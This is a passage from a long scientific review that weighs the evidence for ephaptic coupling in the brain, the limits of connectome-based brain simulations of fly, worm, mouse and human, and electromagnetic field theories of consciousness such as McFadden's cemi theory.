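A bigger problem is that current in tissue consists of moving ions, which can't enter a metal wire. Unless a chemical reaction carries charge across the surface, the wire behaves like a capacitor and blocks steady current. For a wire 0.1 millimetres thick and 2 millimetres long, with a typical capacitance for bare metal of 20 microfarads per square centimetre, the surface presents about 5 million ohms to a current alternating once a second, and about 50,000 ohms at 100 hertz. The surrounding tissue presents only a few thousand ohms, so most of the current would flow around the wire. Tantalum also forms an insulating oxide. The wires may therefore have left the natural currents almost unchanged.

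Mica blocks current, so the plates were the better test. The results count against the idea that seeing a triangle requires an undistorted pattern of current across the visual cortex. They are weak evidence about ephaptic coupling, because a cat could choose the right pattern even if the plates shifted many of its spikes by a few milliseconds.

### Cut fibres with the field left in place

In other experiments, Sperry's group did the reverse, cutting nerve fibres while leaving a field free to pass. They first cut the crossing fibres of a cat's optic nerves, so that each eye sent signals only to its own side of the brain. They then covered one eye with a mask, taught the cat to tell two patterns apart, and moved the mask to the other eye.

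The cat could still do the task if its corpus callosum, the large bundle of fibres that joins the hemispheres, was intact. If the researchers had cut the bundle before training, the learning did not transfer, and a cat could learn contradictory rules with its two eyes. When cats learned by touch which of two pedals to push, 70% to 80% of the learning transferred to the other forepaw in intact animals, and none did after the cut.

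The separated hemispheres still lay side by side in conducting fluid. *Realistic modeling of mesoscopic ephaptic coupling in the human brain*, the source of the earlier figures for the speed of fields in tissue, suggests that fields could carry signals between hemispheres without the corpus callosum. In these cats, any field that crossed the gap wasn't enough to transfer what they had learned. This is little evidence about neurons a fraction of a millimetre apart, where fields are much stronger.

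Sperry's group also made criss-cross cuts through the visual cortex. Four weeks after the operation, the cat with the most extensive cuts performed only slightly below its earlier standard. A field could have crossed those cuts, as it seems to in hippocampal slices. But signals could also have travelled through fibres that run down out of the cortex and back up, so the cat's recovery doesn't favour either explanation.

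### A memory task in two monkeys

Pinotsis and Miller (2023), in *In vivo ephaptic coupling allows memory network formation*, make the much bolder claim that electric fields guide neurons while an animal holds something in memory. They reanalysed recordings from two monkeys. A target appeared at one of six positions around a circle, and the monkey had to remember the position for 750 milliseconds, then look at it to earn water. Grids of 32 electrodes recorded the local field potential in the frontal and supplementary eye fields, which help control eye movements.

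Pinotsis and Miller derived both the neurons' activity and the electric field from the same recordings, rather than measuring them separately. They used one model to estimate the neurons' average membrane voltage. It treated the electrodes as lying along a line and explained about 40% of the variation in the data. They then used a second model to calculate the surrounding electric field from that estimate, on the assumption that the neurons were parallel and active in synchrony.

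Pinotsis and Miller first compared versions of the activity model with and without the field acting back on the neurons. The version with feedback fitted better for four of the six target positions in the frontal eye field and two of the six in the supplementary eye field. They think it overfitted the rest. For some of those positions, it predicted that the field would change the amplitude of neural activity by up to 600%, far more than natural fields do in slices. This comparison gives at best mixed support for the idea that the field affects the neurons.

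Their other main test used Granger causality, which normally tests whether the past of one signal improves predictions of another signal's future. A field acts with practically no delay, so Pinotsis and Miller replaced time with space. They tested whether knowing the field at earlier locations along the line helped to predict neural activity at the next one. For one target in the frontal eye field, the electric field's influence on activity had a strength of 7.83, compared with 0.04 in the other direction. The influence from field to activity was statistically significant for every target at every moment.

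This isn't decisive, because a field can predict activity without affecting it. The field at any location includes contributions from currents at neighbouring locations. Suppose the activities at three neighbouring locations are 3, 1 and 4, with no relation between them, and the field at each location is the activity there plus half the activity on either side. The field in the middle is then 1 + 1.5 + 2 = 4.5. Someone who knew only the first two activities couldn't guess the third, but if they also knew the middle field, they could calculate it as 2 × 4.5 − 2 × 1 − 3 = 4.

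In a longer row of such locations, activity doesn't help to predict the field. If the field readings start just beyond the end of the row, they already reveal all the activity up to the next location. The test would show a strong influence from field to activity and none in reverse, even though the field has no effect on these neurons. The models for the monkeys are more complicated, so the example shows only that the lopsided result could arise without any ephaptic coupling.

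To avoid assuming what they wanted to prove, Pinotsis and Miller took the activity for this test from the version of their model without feedback. They then calculated the field from that activity, so the data could never include a case in which the field differed while the activity stayed the same. Finding out what a field causes requires such a case, and only an intervention can supply it.

Pinotsis and Miller also argue that the field controls the neurons because it is slower and more stable than the neurons are. But the field changes without delay when the currents that produce it change. It may look stable only because it sums the activity of many neurons, whose irregularities partly cancel. Pinotsis and Miller accept that its slow dynamics could have other explanations, such as changes in synapses.

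Pinotsis and Miller also tested whether the two brain areas represented the six targets in similar ways. They found a significant match only for the calculated fields. But the distance they reported between the two areas was about 0.5 for fields, 0.3 for neural activity and 0.2 for the raw recordings, and they define a smaller distance as a closer match. By that definition the fields matched least well, unless the figures are actually correlations.

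Hunt and MacIver cite Pinotsis and Miller's study as direct evidence that ephaptic coupling has a causal role in forming memory networks. Pinotsis and Miller claim only "some evidence supporting the hypothesis".

### Weak currents through the scalp

Passing a weak current through the scalp adds an electric field to the brain without removing the natural one. This can show whether a field of similar strength affects a working brain. *Realistic modeling of mesoscopic ephaptic coupling in the human brain* compares the two kinds of field.

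| Field | Strength (V/m) |
|---|---|
| Modelled peak in an active patch of human cortex, 5.3 cm² in area | 8 to 17 |
| Modelled field on the opposite wall of a narrow fold | About 0.1 |
| Field in the brain from scalp stimulation | 0.1 to 2 |
| Neocortex during a seizure | 3 to 9 |

The modelled peak seems too high for ordinary activity, since it exceeds the field during a seizure. The model assumes that the whole patch is active synchronously. Even so, the natural fields below 5 volts per metre described earlier overlap in strength with those from scalp stimulation. The model also suggests that natural fields don't extend far. With the stronger of two realistic source strengths, the field reached 0.1 volts per metre on the opposite wall only where the fold was about 1.4 millimetres wide or less.

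The same study used brain scans of 401 people aged 16 to 83 to calculate an index of how well the folds of each brain should support ephaptic coupling. The index fell with age, and the researchers speculate that weaker coupling contributes to cognitive decline. But the index is calculated from the shape of the cortex, not from measurements of fields or cognition. Age explained 34% of the variation in the index, but only about 7% after a correction for the uneven sizes of the triangles that made up each brain's digital surface.

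Hunt and MacIver report that scalp stimulation can change behaviour and cognition at 0.4 to 0.8 volts per metre, and they count this as independent support for ephaptic coupling. But Vöröslakos and colleagues (2018) found that in rats and human cadavers, the skull and the soft tissue over it kept about 75% of the current from reaching the brain. In living rats, only fields of at least 1 volt per metre affected the firing of neurons. If that threshold holds for people, much human stimulation is too weak to act on the brain directly.

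Asamoah and colleagues (2019) proposed another route, through nerves in the skin, where the current is strongest. Rhythmic signals from those nerves could then drive the cortex through ordinary synapses. Their experiments on rats and people indicated that this route could account for most of the reported effects of alternating current on the motor system. A change in behaviour during scalp stimulation therefore doesn't by itself show that a field in the brain caused it.

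Recordings from single neurons are more convincing. Krause and colleagues (2019) applied alternating currents to the scalps of alert monkeys, at strengths typical of human studies. The current changed when neurons fired but not how often, much as weak fields do in slices. The effect depended on the current's frequency and the position of the electrodes, and control experiments made it unlikely that the neurons were responding to sensations the current caused. In 2020 the same group found that neurons still fired in time with the current after an anaesthetic had numbed the skin. Weak fields can therefore change the timing of neurons in an awake primate. They may do so below the threshold found in rats, because a small shift in timing is easier to produce than a change in firing rate.

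Krause and colleagues (2022) later found that the effect depended on how the neurons were already firing. Neurons that had been firing independently of the brain's rhythms began to follow the current, while neurons already locked to a rhythm often became less regular. The applied field may have partly cancelled a natural field that was helping to synchronise them, or it may just have pushed them at the wrong moments. The experiment can't distinguish these possibilities.

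### Cancelling the natural field during a task

A more direct test would cancel the natural electric field while an animal performed a task, without blocking any synapses. Chiang and colleagues cancelled the field at one place in a hippocampal slice, and the wave stopped there. In a monkey, electrodes in the frontal eye field could record the voltage during the 750-millisecond delay while a computer sent an opposing current through other electrodes nearby. Keeping the electrodes inside the skull would avoid stimulating the nerves in the skin.

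The experiment would also need trials with no current, trials with a current that strengthened the natural field, and trials that replayed a cancelling current recorded on another occasion. The replayed current would be just as strong but wouldn't match the field present at the time. If the monkey forgot targets only when the current cancelled the actual field, its memory would depend on that field. If the replayed current impaired memory just as much, stimulation was probably disturbing the neurons in some other way. Recording spikes would show whether their timing changed before the monkey made a mistake.

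The cancelling current would have to follow the field with very little delay. A delay of 1 millisecond would leave about 6% of a 10-hertz field but 62% of a 100-hertz field.

Even without a delay, the cancellation would be incomplete, as it was when Fröhlich and McCormick applied a reversed field to ferret slices. Electrodes placed around a patch of tissue can cancel only the smoother part of the field, which many neurons share. If the monkey still remembered every target, that shared part would be unnecessary for the task, but neighbouring neurons could still affect one another through local fields.

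*A new variant of the electromagnetic field theory of consciousness* proposes the cruder experiment of placing an electrically shielding membrane between the hemispheres without cutting any nerves. The experiment is mainly meant to show whether consciousness divides. It looks less promising as a test of behaviour, because the field between the hemispheres did not transfer learning in Sperry's cats.

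In a computer model, a researcher could cancel the electric field exactly by deleting one term from the equations. If a model of the frontal eye field stored targets in memory equally well without that term, an emulation might not need the term for this task. The comparison would be informative only if the model's neurons had realistic shapes and synchrony.

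## What brain models achieve without these factors

Several large brain models run without glia, neuromodulators, hormones or electric fields. If such a model predicts an animal's behaviour well, the missing factors probably matter little for that behaviour, at least under the conditions tested. If it fails, one of them may be the cause. The fruit-fly model of Shiu and colleagues is a useful first example because they compared 164 of its predictions with experiments on flies.

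### Feeding and grooming in the fly model

The model has 127,400 neurons, all with the same constants. The number of synapses between them comes from the connectome. Each neuron excites or inhibits others depending on its transmitter, which software inferred from microscope images. Shiu and colleagues fitted only one number, the strength of a single synapse. They chose it so that when the sugar-sensing neurons fired 100 times a second, a motor neuron called MN9 fired at about 80% of its maximum. MN9 helps extend the proboscis, the fly's mouthpart, when the fly tastes food.

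Earlier experiments had found ten types of neuron that respond to sugar and can make a fly extend its proboscis. All ten responded to sugar in the model, and eight could activate MN9. Five are also necessary for the response to sugar, and the model identified three of them. It also predicted that taste neurons called Ir94e would suppress feeding, though not when the sugar was strong. Researchers had thought these neurons attracted flies to food, but when Shiu and colleagues activated them with light, the flies behaved as the model predicted.

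Two groups of touch-sensing neurons in the fly's antennae form synapses with a cell that triggers grooming, one with 103 synapses and the other with 78. The model simulated both groups and predicted that only the first would strongly activate the cell, although synapse counts alone suggest that both should activate it. Recordings from flies matched the prediction.

The model got 91% of its 164 predictions right. That figure slightly overstates how well it predicts, because 106 of the predictions came from a screen in which the researchers activated one cell type at a time and watched whether the proboscis extended. Only 14 types made it extend, so guessing "no" every time would have been right 87% of the time. The model was right 95% of the time in the screen and found 10 of the 14 types. Outside the screen, it was right 84% of the time.

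Shiu and colleagues also shuffled the connection strengths at random. Sugar then activated MN9 in only 1 of 100 simulations, compared with every simulation using the real connectome. The wiring matters a great deal in this pathway, but the control doesn't show that wiring is enough for other behaviour. Each simulation lasted one second, and the tests did not cover learning, sleep, courtship or how a fly's responses change as it fills up.

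The experimenters also chose the flies' internal state to suit each test. They dried flies out for three hours before testing the response to water, and let flies drink their fill before testing Ir94e neurons with sugar water. Thirst changes how a fly responds to water, but the model doesn't include it. Preparing the flies this way roughly fixed the levels of whatever hormones and neuromodulators signal thirst.

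One of the model's failures points to chemistry it leaves out. Silencing a cell type called Usnea makes flies less likely to extend the proboscis, but the model did not predict this. Shiu and colleagues suspected that Usnea releases a neuropeptide. When they suppressed, only in Usnea cells, a gene needed to process neuropeptides, the flies behaved as if those cells had been silenced.

Another failure probably has a different cause: every neuron in the model is silent until something excites it. A cell type called Phantom seems to work by inhibiting a neuron that inhibits others, so in the model it has no activity to suppress. A wrong prediction therefore isn't necessarily evidence that the model needs glia or neuromodulators.

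### A virtual body for the fly

In March 2026 Eon Systems, where Shiu now works, connected the model to a simulated body. According to the company's *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), the fly follows taste cues towards food, stops to groom when virtual dust collects on it, and then eats. The simulated brain and body exchange signals every 15 milliseconds.

The brain model controls only part of what the simulated fly does. A fly has more than 1,000 descending neurons, which carry commands from the brain to the body, and the program uses only a few. The team set by hand how strongly each of these affects speed or turning. Separate controllers, trained to imitate real flies, then move the legs. Visual signals enter the brain model but have little effect on behavior.

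Eon Systems says its demonstration largely lacks internal state, learning and hormonal changes, among other things, and warns against treating it as proof that structure alone is sufficient. The original model already reproduced the brain's part in feeding and grooming, so adding a body provides little new evidence about the omitted factors.

### Signals that the worm's wiring doesn't predict

Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023) ran a broader test in the roundworm *C. elegans*, described in *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*. They used light to activate neurons one at a time in 113 immobilised worms and recorded calcium in the other neurons of the head. They measured 23,433 pairs of neurons, about two-thirds of the possible pairs in the head. In 1,310 pairs, activating one neuron reliably changed the other's activity.

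Randi and colleagues then simulated the experiment with a model built from the worm's connectome, in which signals could travel along every path, not only across direct synapses. Neuron pairs with large predicted responses tended to have larger measured ones, but the overall agreement was poor. *R*² was below zero, so the predictions were less accurate than assigning every pair the average response. A connection's strength, and whether it excites or inhibits, often can't be read from the wiring, so they next fitted those properties to the measurements without adding any connections to the wiring diagram. The agreement improved but remained poor.

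They also repeated the measurements in 18 mutant worms that lacked UNC-31, a protein involved in releasing neuropeptides and monoamines such as dopamine. If the model fails because it lacks these signals, worms that release fewer of them should match it more closely. The mutants did, although the agreement was still poor. These chemicals therefore seem to explain part of the gap, and wrong assumptions about strengths, signs or timing may explain much of the rest.

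The clearest case is the neuron RID, which has only a few weak outgoing synapses. Activating RID produced strong responses in three types of neuron that the wiring model predicted would not respond. In the mutants, those responses shrank or disappeared. All three types have receptors for peptides that RID makes.

A wider search found 53 pairs that were connected in ordinary worms but not in the mutants. The worm's neuropeptide map shows which neurons could signal without synapses, and the 53 pairs are candidates for neurons that do. Signals within these pairs were about as fast as those within other pairs, and some took less than a second. A modeller therefore can't assume that neuropeptides only set a slow background.

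Fifty-three is a small share of 1,310, but the search used strict criteria and probably missed many pairs. The worms were also abnormal, because the genes that made the experiment possible slowed them to 0.03 millimetres a second or less, compared with 0.15 in ordinary worms. Randi and colleagues add that diffusing peptides may suit a very small animal better than a large brain.

The worm results look much worse than the fly results partly because the tests differ. Shiu and colleagues mostly predicted whether a neuron would respond or a behaviour would occur at all, in two pathways that run from sense organs to movement. Randi and colleagues compared the sizes of responses across most of the worm's head. The fly model might do badly on that test too, since Shiu and colleagues don't expect its absolute firing rates to be accurate.

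### Larger models of mouse and human brains

In November 2025 the Allen Institute and its Japanese partners announced a simulation of the whole mouse cortex on the Fugaku supercomputer. The model has almost ten million neurons, 26 billion synapses and 86 regions, according to Dueweke (2025). Anton Arkhipov, one of the project's leaders, told GeekWire that each neuron has hundreds of compartments, so it can have different voltages in different branches. Simulating one second of activity took up to 32 seconds.

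Arkhipov said that the model lacks plasticity, the effects of neuromodulators and a very detailed representation of sensory input. Dueweke describes ion flows, membrane voltages and synapses, but does not mention glia or electric fields between cells. *Specifications and Limitations*, part of the documentation for the simulation software Neulite, lists one synapse model and constant current as the default input. Electric fields might be the easiest missing feature to add, because the model already calculates currents in neurons with realistic shapes.

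In September 2026, Feng, Lyu and colleagues ran an even larger simulation in *CerebroSim*, with as many neurons as a human brain. It used leaky integrate-and-fire neurons and synapses that never change.

| Model | Neurons | Source of the wiring | Evidence reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fly brain (Shiu and colleagues) | 127,400 | Synapses traced in one fly | 164 predictions compared with experiments |
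| Mouse cortex (Dueweke) | Almost 10 million | Databases of cell types and connections | Simulated resting activity |
| Human brain (Feng and colleagues) | 86 billion | Brain scans, with individual synapses drawn at random | Computing speed, and firing patterns in a sample of 5,638 neurons |

The human model has about 675,000 times as many neurons as the fly model, but it contains far less information about any particular brain. The scans determine only how many neurons the model puts in each small block of tissue and how strongly the blocks connect. The program draws the strengths and delays of individual synapses from normal distributions. To save memory, it can regenerate synapses from a random seed when a neuron fires instead of storing them. A different seed would produce different synapses that fitted the scans equally well, so the model can't contain anyone's memories.

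Simulating 100 trillion synapses is an engineering achievement that tests the computer and the software, but it does not test the choice of what to simulate. Arkhipov similarly says of the mouse cortex that creating a model "does not mean that such a model is complete or accurate".

### How fitting can hide an omitted factor

Shiu and colleagues fitted a strength of 0.275 millivolts per synapse. Suppose, for illustration, that a real synapse contributes 0.2 millivolts, and that a neuromodulator present in hungry flies multiplies this by 1.375. A modeller who used data only from hungry flies would fit a strength of 0.275 millivolts without including the neuromodulator in the model.

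This model would also correctly predict new data from hungry flies, so the usual test on data held back from the fitting wouldn't reveal the omission. The error would appear once the fly had eaten. A real neuron would then need about 220 simultaneous excitatory spikes to fire, instead of 160, so one that received 190 would fall silent while its counterpart in the model kept firing.

The fly model has little room for such errors because it has only one fitted number, but other models have more. Feng and colleagues give their model neurons random background input to represent activity that doesn't come from the simulated synapses. Increasing that input could imitate a constant level of a neuromodulator that makes neurons more excitable. A trained leg controller like the virtual fly's could also produce normal-looking steps from rather poor commands.

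The test may also be too coarse to reveal the omission. When Shiu and colleagues weakened every synapse by 30%, adjusting the sensory input to compensate, the model's accuracy fell from 91% to 85%. Strengthening every synapse by 30% gave 88%. They reasonably present this as evidence that the model is robust, but it also means that a neuromodulator with a similar effect on every synapse could easily go unnoticed in these tests.

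### What a one-second test can't show

A slow factor hardly changes during a short test. In the simple model of zebrafish that give up, astroglial calcium has a time constant of 30 seconds, so it covers only about 3% of the distance to its new level in one second. A hormone effect with a time constant of 6 hours covers about 0.005%. A model without either factor could therefore do as well in a one-second test as a model with both. Repeating the test a thousand times wouldn't reveal the difference if every run started from the same resting state.

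Short tests can still reveal that an animal needs a slow factor. The Usnea experiment did this for neuropeptides, using a response that takes a few seconds at most. But it tested only whether the animal needs neuropeptides, not whether their level has to change, so a constant supply might be enough.

A test can reveal slow changes only if it lasts long enough for them to happen. A modeller could follow a simulated fly from hungry to full, or test a simulated mouse's memory after a day and again after a month, without resetting the model in between.

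### Adding and removing one factor

An ablation test compares versions of a model that differ in one factor. Linssen and Koene propose a battery of tests for scoring them. It starts with network activity, such as firing rates, the intervals between spikes and correlations between neurons. It then covers behaviour, such as remembering a figure across a delay, adapting when the rule for sorting cards changes, and recalling personal memories. They also recommend comparisons with surrogate models, mainly to check numerical settings such as the length of a time step. A copy of the model without astrocytes could also serve as a surrogate.

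For the neuromodulator in the hungry fly, a researcher could build four versions:

- one without the neuromodulator
- one with the neuromodulator held at a constant level
- one in which its level follows the fly's own hunger
- one in which it follows the hunger record of a different fly

The researcher would fit each version separately to the same data on how hungry and full flies respond to sugar. Otherwise, removing a factor could make the predictions worse just because the other constants were chosen to work with it. The researcher would then test how well each version predicts a behaviour not used in the fitting, such as how long the fly keeps searching for food.

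If the version that follows the fly's own hunger predicted this best, the model would need to include changes in the neuromodulator's level. The version with another fly's record controls for flexibility, since an extra variable often improves a fit even when it has no biological meaning. In this example, the first two versions would become identical after fitting, because a constant neuromodulator level only scales the synapses and the fitted weight absorbs it. Any advantage would also have to exceed the variation between repeated tests of the same fly.

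Shiu and colleagues ran something close to an ablation test by changing one assumption in their model. Glutamate can excite or inhibit neurons in flies, and the model treats it as inhibitory. When they made it excitatory, many predictions stayed the same, but bitter taste no longer suppressed feeding, and the false-positive rate in the activation screen rose from 1% to 16%. A single overall score could have hidden the loss of the bitter response, so researchers should report results for each behaviour separately.

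The worm atlas provides another ready-made test. *A data-driven biology-based network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics* simulates stimulating a core set of neurons one at a time and compares the resulting map with the measured one. Modellers could do the same with and without peptide links, comparing the model that has them with ordinary worms and the model that lacks them with the mutants.

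Linssen and Koene present a proposal and report no ablation of glia, neuromodulators or electric fields. They consider even a comprehensive battery of tests necessary but not sufficient for judging fidelity. Zanichelli and colleagues say the field still lacks standard evaluation criteria, and call for tests that include behaviour in a body and responses to controlled disturbances.

The order in which factors are tested also matters. In fly larvae, astrocytes responded to dopamine only after tyramine had arrived. A modeller who added astrocytes but not tyramine might therefore see no change and wrongly conclude that astrocytes are unnecessary. Starting with the most complete model available and removing one factor at a time would avoid that mistake, but it could miss a factor whose role another factor can fill, so the modeller would also have to remove some factors in pairs.

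## Electromagnetic field theories of consciousness

Through ephaptic coupling, the brain's electromagnetic field is at most one more cause of what neurons do. A few theorists go much further and hold that the field is consciousness itself, which would make it a constitutive factor, meaning part of what a mental state is.

### From Köhler's currents to three field theories

Lashley and Sperry used metal and mica to try to disrupt the currents Köhler had proposed. Köhler believed that an experience and the brain process behind it must have the same structure. McFadden (2013) recounts in *The CEMI Field Theory* that this idea led to the near abandonment of Gestalt psychology in the late 1950s, when neurobiologists settled on the neuron as the brain's unit of computation.

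The philosopher Karl Popper and the neurophysiologist Benjamin Libet revived the idea of a unifying field in the 1990s, but neither identified it with any field known to physics (McFadden, *Carving Nature at its Joints*, 2023). In 2000 the biologist Johnjoe McFadden and the neurophysiologist Susan Pockett each published a book proposing that the unifying field was the ordinary electromagnetic field. E. Roy John, who studied brain waves, published a similar theory in 2001, in which he treated departures from the brain's usual level of synchrony as the information that consciousness contains.

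These fields are patterns of local field potentials, which electrodes routinely record. Pockett (2012), in *The Electromagnetic Field Theory of Consciousness*, stresses that this distinguishes them from Köhler's currents, whose existence was hypothetical.

### Whether the conscious field does anything

McFadden's conscious electromagnetic information (cemi) theory identifies consciousness with information in the brain's electromagnetic field that acts on neurons and, through them, affects speech and other actions. In this theory, we experience that influence as free will.

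Pockett at first agreed that a conscious field could drive behaviour, but objected in 2002 that the field's patterns fade within a few millimetres and that most of them arise too far from the neurons that start movements. Pockett responded by denying that consciousness starts movements at all. Some of the evidence comes from patients who were awake during brain surgery. When surgeons stimulated the premotor cortex, patients moved but firmly denied it. Strong stimulation of the parietal cortex made patients believe they had moved when their muscles were inactive. These results show that movement and awareness of movement can occur separately. They don't rule out that experience influences what a person does later, and Pockett accepts that long-term planning may be conscious.

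In *Consciousness Is a Thing, Not a Process*, Pockett (2017) holds that the electromagnetic field acts on the neurons that produced it, and must do so for anyone to report an experience, but doesn't directly start voluntary actions. This position is more moderate than the one people often attribute to Pockett when they contrast an idle field with McFadden's active one. It is also easier to defend, because if the field had no effects, our talk about our experiences would have nothing to do with our having them.

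Pockett also tries to say which fields are conscious. Most of the cortex has six layers, but motor areas lack layer 4, whose star-shaped cells produce hardly any field. Pockett proposed that a conscious field must have a region of negative voltage at the top and two regions of positive voltage beneath it, separated by the electrically neutral layer that these cells create. Recordings from the auditory cortex of awake monkeys only partly matched this pattern. The negative region reached deeper than predicted, and the positive region was confined to the bottom layers.

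Pockett counts the lack of awareness in motor cortex as a successful prediction, but the hypothesis started from that observation, so the observation can't also confirm it. The hypothesis also implies that animals without a six-layered cortex, including all birds, are not conscious.

### McFadden's argument in four steps

The fullest statement of the case for the cemi theory is in McFadden (2020), *Integrating information in the brain's EM field*. It runs roughly as follows:

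1. Conscious experience is unified. Someone looking at a tree sees one tree, although different neurons handle its colour, texture and outline.
2. Circuits integrate information only over time. Their output depends on earlier inputs, but those inputs may have changed by the time the output appears, so no physical state contains the whole at any one moment.
3. A field integrates information in space. Its value at each point depends on charges in many places at the same moment.
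4. The brain's electromagnetic field is therefore the physical substrate of experience.

Some psychologists would reject the first step of the argument. They think the richness and unity of a visual scene are an illusion, because we take in only a few objects at a time. In an earlier chapter, also called *The CEMI Field Theory* (2006), McFadden replies that even one object is complex. A drawing of an impossible triangle looks impossible only to someone who grasps how all its corners fit together. This is a fair reply, and the argument requires only the unity involved in perceiving a single object.

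The argument has a gap between steps 3 and 4. McFadden quotes the physicist Rolf Landauer's remark that information is physical, and infers that integrated information needs a physically integrated substrate. Landauer's remark implies only that some physical state must carry the information. A brain can represent a loud noise without being loud, and it might represent a single tree using many separate parts. McFadden has given up the idea that the field looks like the tree, but his inference still relies on Köhler's assumption that experience and brain process share a structure.

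Step 2 also treats neurons and fields unequally. McFadden objects that a neuron has only one firing rate, which can't contain a whole scene. But the voltage at one point in the field is also only one number. McFadden has to look at the pattern across many points to find enough detail for a scene, and a defender of neurons can do the same with many neurons.

### Where a field does its computing

McFadden illustrates steps 2 and 3 with an AND gate, a device whose output is 1 only when both inputs are 1. In an ordinary gate, the output appears after the inputs, and an output of 0 doesn't reveal which inputs produced it. In the field version, each of two transmitters oscillates to signal 1 or stays silent to signal 0. A receiver somewhere in the overlap of their fields responds only when both are oscillating. McFadden concludes that the computation fills the whole space of the field.

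Suppose each transmitter adds one unit to the field at the receiver, and consider two receivers with different thresholds:

| Transmitters oscillating | Field at the receiver | Receiver with a threshold of 1.5 | Receiver with a threshold of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | Silent | Silent |
| One | 1 | Silent | Responds |
| Both | 2 | Responds | Responds |

The first receiver computes AND and the second computes OR, which requires only one active input. Both receive the same field. The field only adds the inputs, because fields in tissue superpose linearly, and the receiver applies the threshold that turns the sum into a decision. McFadden writes in the caption that the receiver implements the AND rule. In a brain the receiver is a neuron, which takes time to respond, so the field gate integrates over time as well.

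Whether the gate works also depends on the receiver's position. If the field falls with the square of distance, a receiver twice as far from one transmitter as from the other gets one unit from the first and four from the second. With a threshold of 1.5, the nearer transmitter alone can trigger it, so it no longer computes AND. McFadden compares the brain's field to a wifi signal that a phone can pick up anywhere in range, but this gate would need a different threshold at almost every position.

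Linear addition also undermines McFadden's explanation of why we can't read a book while holding a conversation. He argues that two thoughts in one field interfere like the ripples from two stones in a pond. But waves in a linear medium pass through one another unchanged, as the signals from thousands of radio stations do. If two thoughts do interfere, the neurons that respond to the field must be responsible, and neurons can compete for synapses without a field.

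The psychologist William Uttal criticised McFadden's and other field theories in *Neural Theories of Mind* (2005). He thought that the mind depends on the detailed interactions of huge numbers of neurons, and that signals which pool their activity, such as brain waves, lose those details. The voltage at a single point does lose them, but the field as a whole loses less, because someone who knew the voltage everywhere in the tissue, and how well the tissue conducts, could calculate the net current at every place. That information is still spread across the tissue, much as it is in the neurons. McFadden needs the field to keep all the detail and also bring it together, but it doesn't do both at any single point.

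### The reach of one neuron

McFadden estimates that the field of one firing neuron extends about 80 micrometres and reaches about 200 other neurons. In the 2006 chapter, he bases the calculation on a computer model of pyramidal cells, in which one cell's spike changed the voltage inside its neighbours by between a few microvolts and 0.8 millivolts, depending on distance. He took the limit of the spike's influence to be the distance at which the resulting field across a neighbour's membrane drops to 2,600 volts per metre, the level of thermal noise there. That distance was 73 to 77 micrometres. In a sheet of cortex with 10,000 neurons per square millimetre, a circle of that radius contains a little under 200 neurons.

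The threshold of 2,600 volts per metre is low, since across a membrane 5 nanometres thick it amounts to only 13 microvolts, less than a tenth of a pyramidal neuron's internal noise. One spike would therefore hardly affect most of the 200 neurons. Many neurons firing together could affect them substantially, which is why McFadden's theory depends heavily on synchrony.

The field's short reach is also a problem for the claim that it unifies experience. Surgeons sometimes cut the corpus callosum to treat epilepsy, and afterwards the two hemispheres can seem to have separate minds, although they still share one electromagnetic field. Sharing a field therefore isn't sufficient for sharing an experience. McFadden answers that fields are too weak to carry information from one hemisphere to the other unaided, so relays of synchronised neurons have to carry it, and the operation cuts those relays.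 This explains the patients well enough, but it makes unity between distant parts of the brain depend on signals travelling along nerve fibres, which is the kind of integration described as inadequate in step 2.

The 2006 chapter has another argument for unity, based on relativity. A photon travelling at the speed of light would experience no time between its creation and its absorption, so from the field's point of view all its information is in one place. But relativity defines no point of view for a photon, since no observer can travel alongside light. The argument, if it worked, would also apply to starlight and imply that the light of all stars is unified.

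Jones (2016), in *Neuroelectrical Approaches To Binding Problems*, separates how brain processes come together from why this should produce a unified experience. Even if a field explained the first, the second would remain an open question. Jones, a field theorist, thinks fields may help with both.

### Synchrony, seizures and the cerebellum

The cemi theory predicts that awareness goes with synchronous firing, because synchronised neurons produce a much stronger field than unsynchronised ones. Many experiments have found that awareness and synchrony do go together. In one experiment McFadden cites, monkeys pulled a lever when they saw a target disappear. Slow changes in the local field potential followed what the monkeys saw, but the firing rates of neurons in the first two visual areas didn't.

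Elsewhere, however, firing rates do follow perception. Pockett describes experiments in which a monkey was shown a different picture in each eye, so that it perceived the two pictures alternately. In two areas further along the visual pathway, about 90% of the cells fired only when the monkey perceived the picture they were tuned to.

Inputs that arrive together can make a neuron fire when staggered ones would not, as in the myelin example. This is a simple reason why synchrony should matter to neurons themselves, though McFadden says there is no obvious one. A theory without a field would therefore also predict that synchrony accompanies awareness.

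Seizures look like a counterexample, because neurons in a seizure are highly synchronised and the person often loses consciousness. McFadden replies that the field must also contain information. In an absence seizure, which causes a brief blank spell, a strong rhythm of 2 to 4 cycles a second spreads across both hemispheres and wipes out the varied patterns that thoughts need. The reply makes sense, because a hundred groups of neurons have about 10³⁰ possible patterns if they switch on and off independently, but only two if they all switch together.

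Past some point, more synchrony means less consciousness, which also weakens the link between synchrony and awareness. McFadden lists the degree of synchrony that consciousness requires among the unanswered questions. Pockett faces the same problem with dreamless sleep, when slow waves are very large, and concludes that a conscious field must have the right spatial pattern as well as enough power. Both replies are reasonable, but neither shows that the field is necessary, because neurons firing in synchrony also carry little information, and that could explain the loss of consciousness without it.

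The cerebellum is a harder case for McFadden. It contains most of the brain's neurons, yet its activity doesn't seem to be conscious. *Carving Nature at its Joints* attributes this to the cerebellum's tight folds, where neighbouring currents run in opposite directions and cancel. But currents that cancel when measured from outside the head still produce a field between adjacent cells. Some of the best evidence that natural fields influence neurons in awake animals comes from the cerebellum's Purkinje cells, whose fields help them fire together. If a conscious field is one that acts on neurons, the theory has to explain why the cerebellum's field isn't conscious.

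### The boundary problem

Even if a field could unify experience, the theory would still have to explain what stops that unity from spreading. Gómez-Emilsson and Percy (2023), in *Don't forget the boundary problem!*, trace this problem to the philosopher Gregg Rosenberg and divide it into five questions: why experience has a sharp edge, why each part of the brain doesn't have a separate mind, why a whole crowd doesn't have one mind, why we can't share our neighbours' experiences, and why the edge stays roughly where it is from one moment to the next. A field offers no obvious answers, because it weakens with distance but never ends.

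McFadden has suggested that the conductive fluid around the brain acts as a Faraday cage, a conducting shell that blocks outside electric fields. Gómez-Emilsson and Percy reply that two brains should then merge into one mind if somebody removed the fluid or connected their fields. The brain's own field also passes out through the fluid, which is why electrodes on the scalp can record it. McFadden also suggests that only a sufficiently complex field is conscious, which is meant to exclude toasters, but this restates the problem without specifying how complex the field must be.

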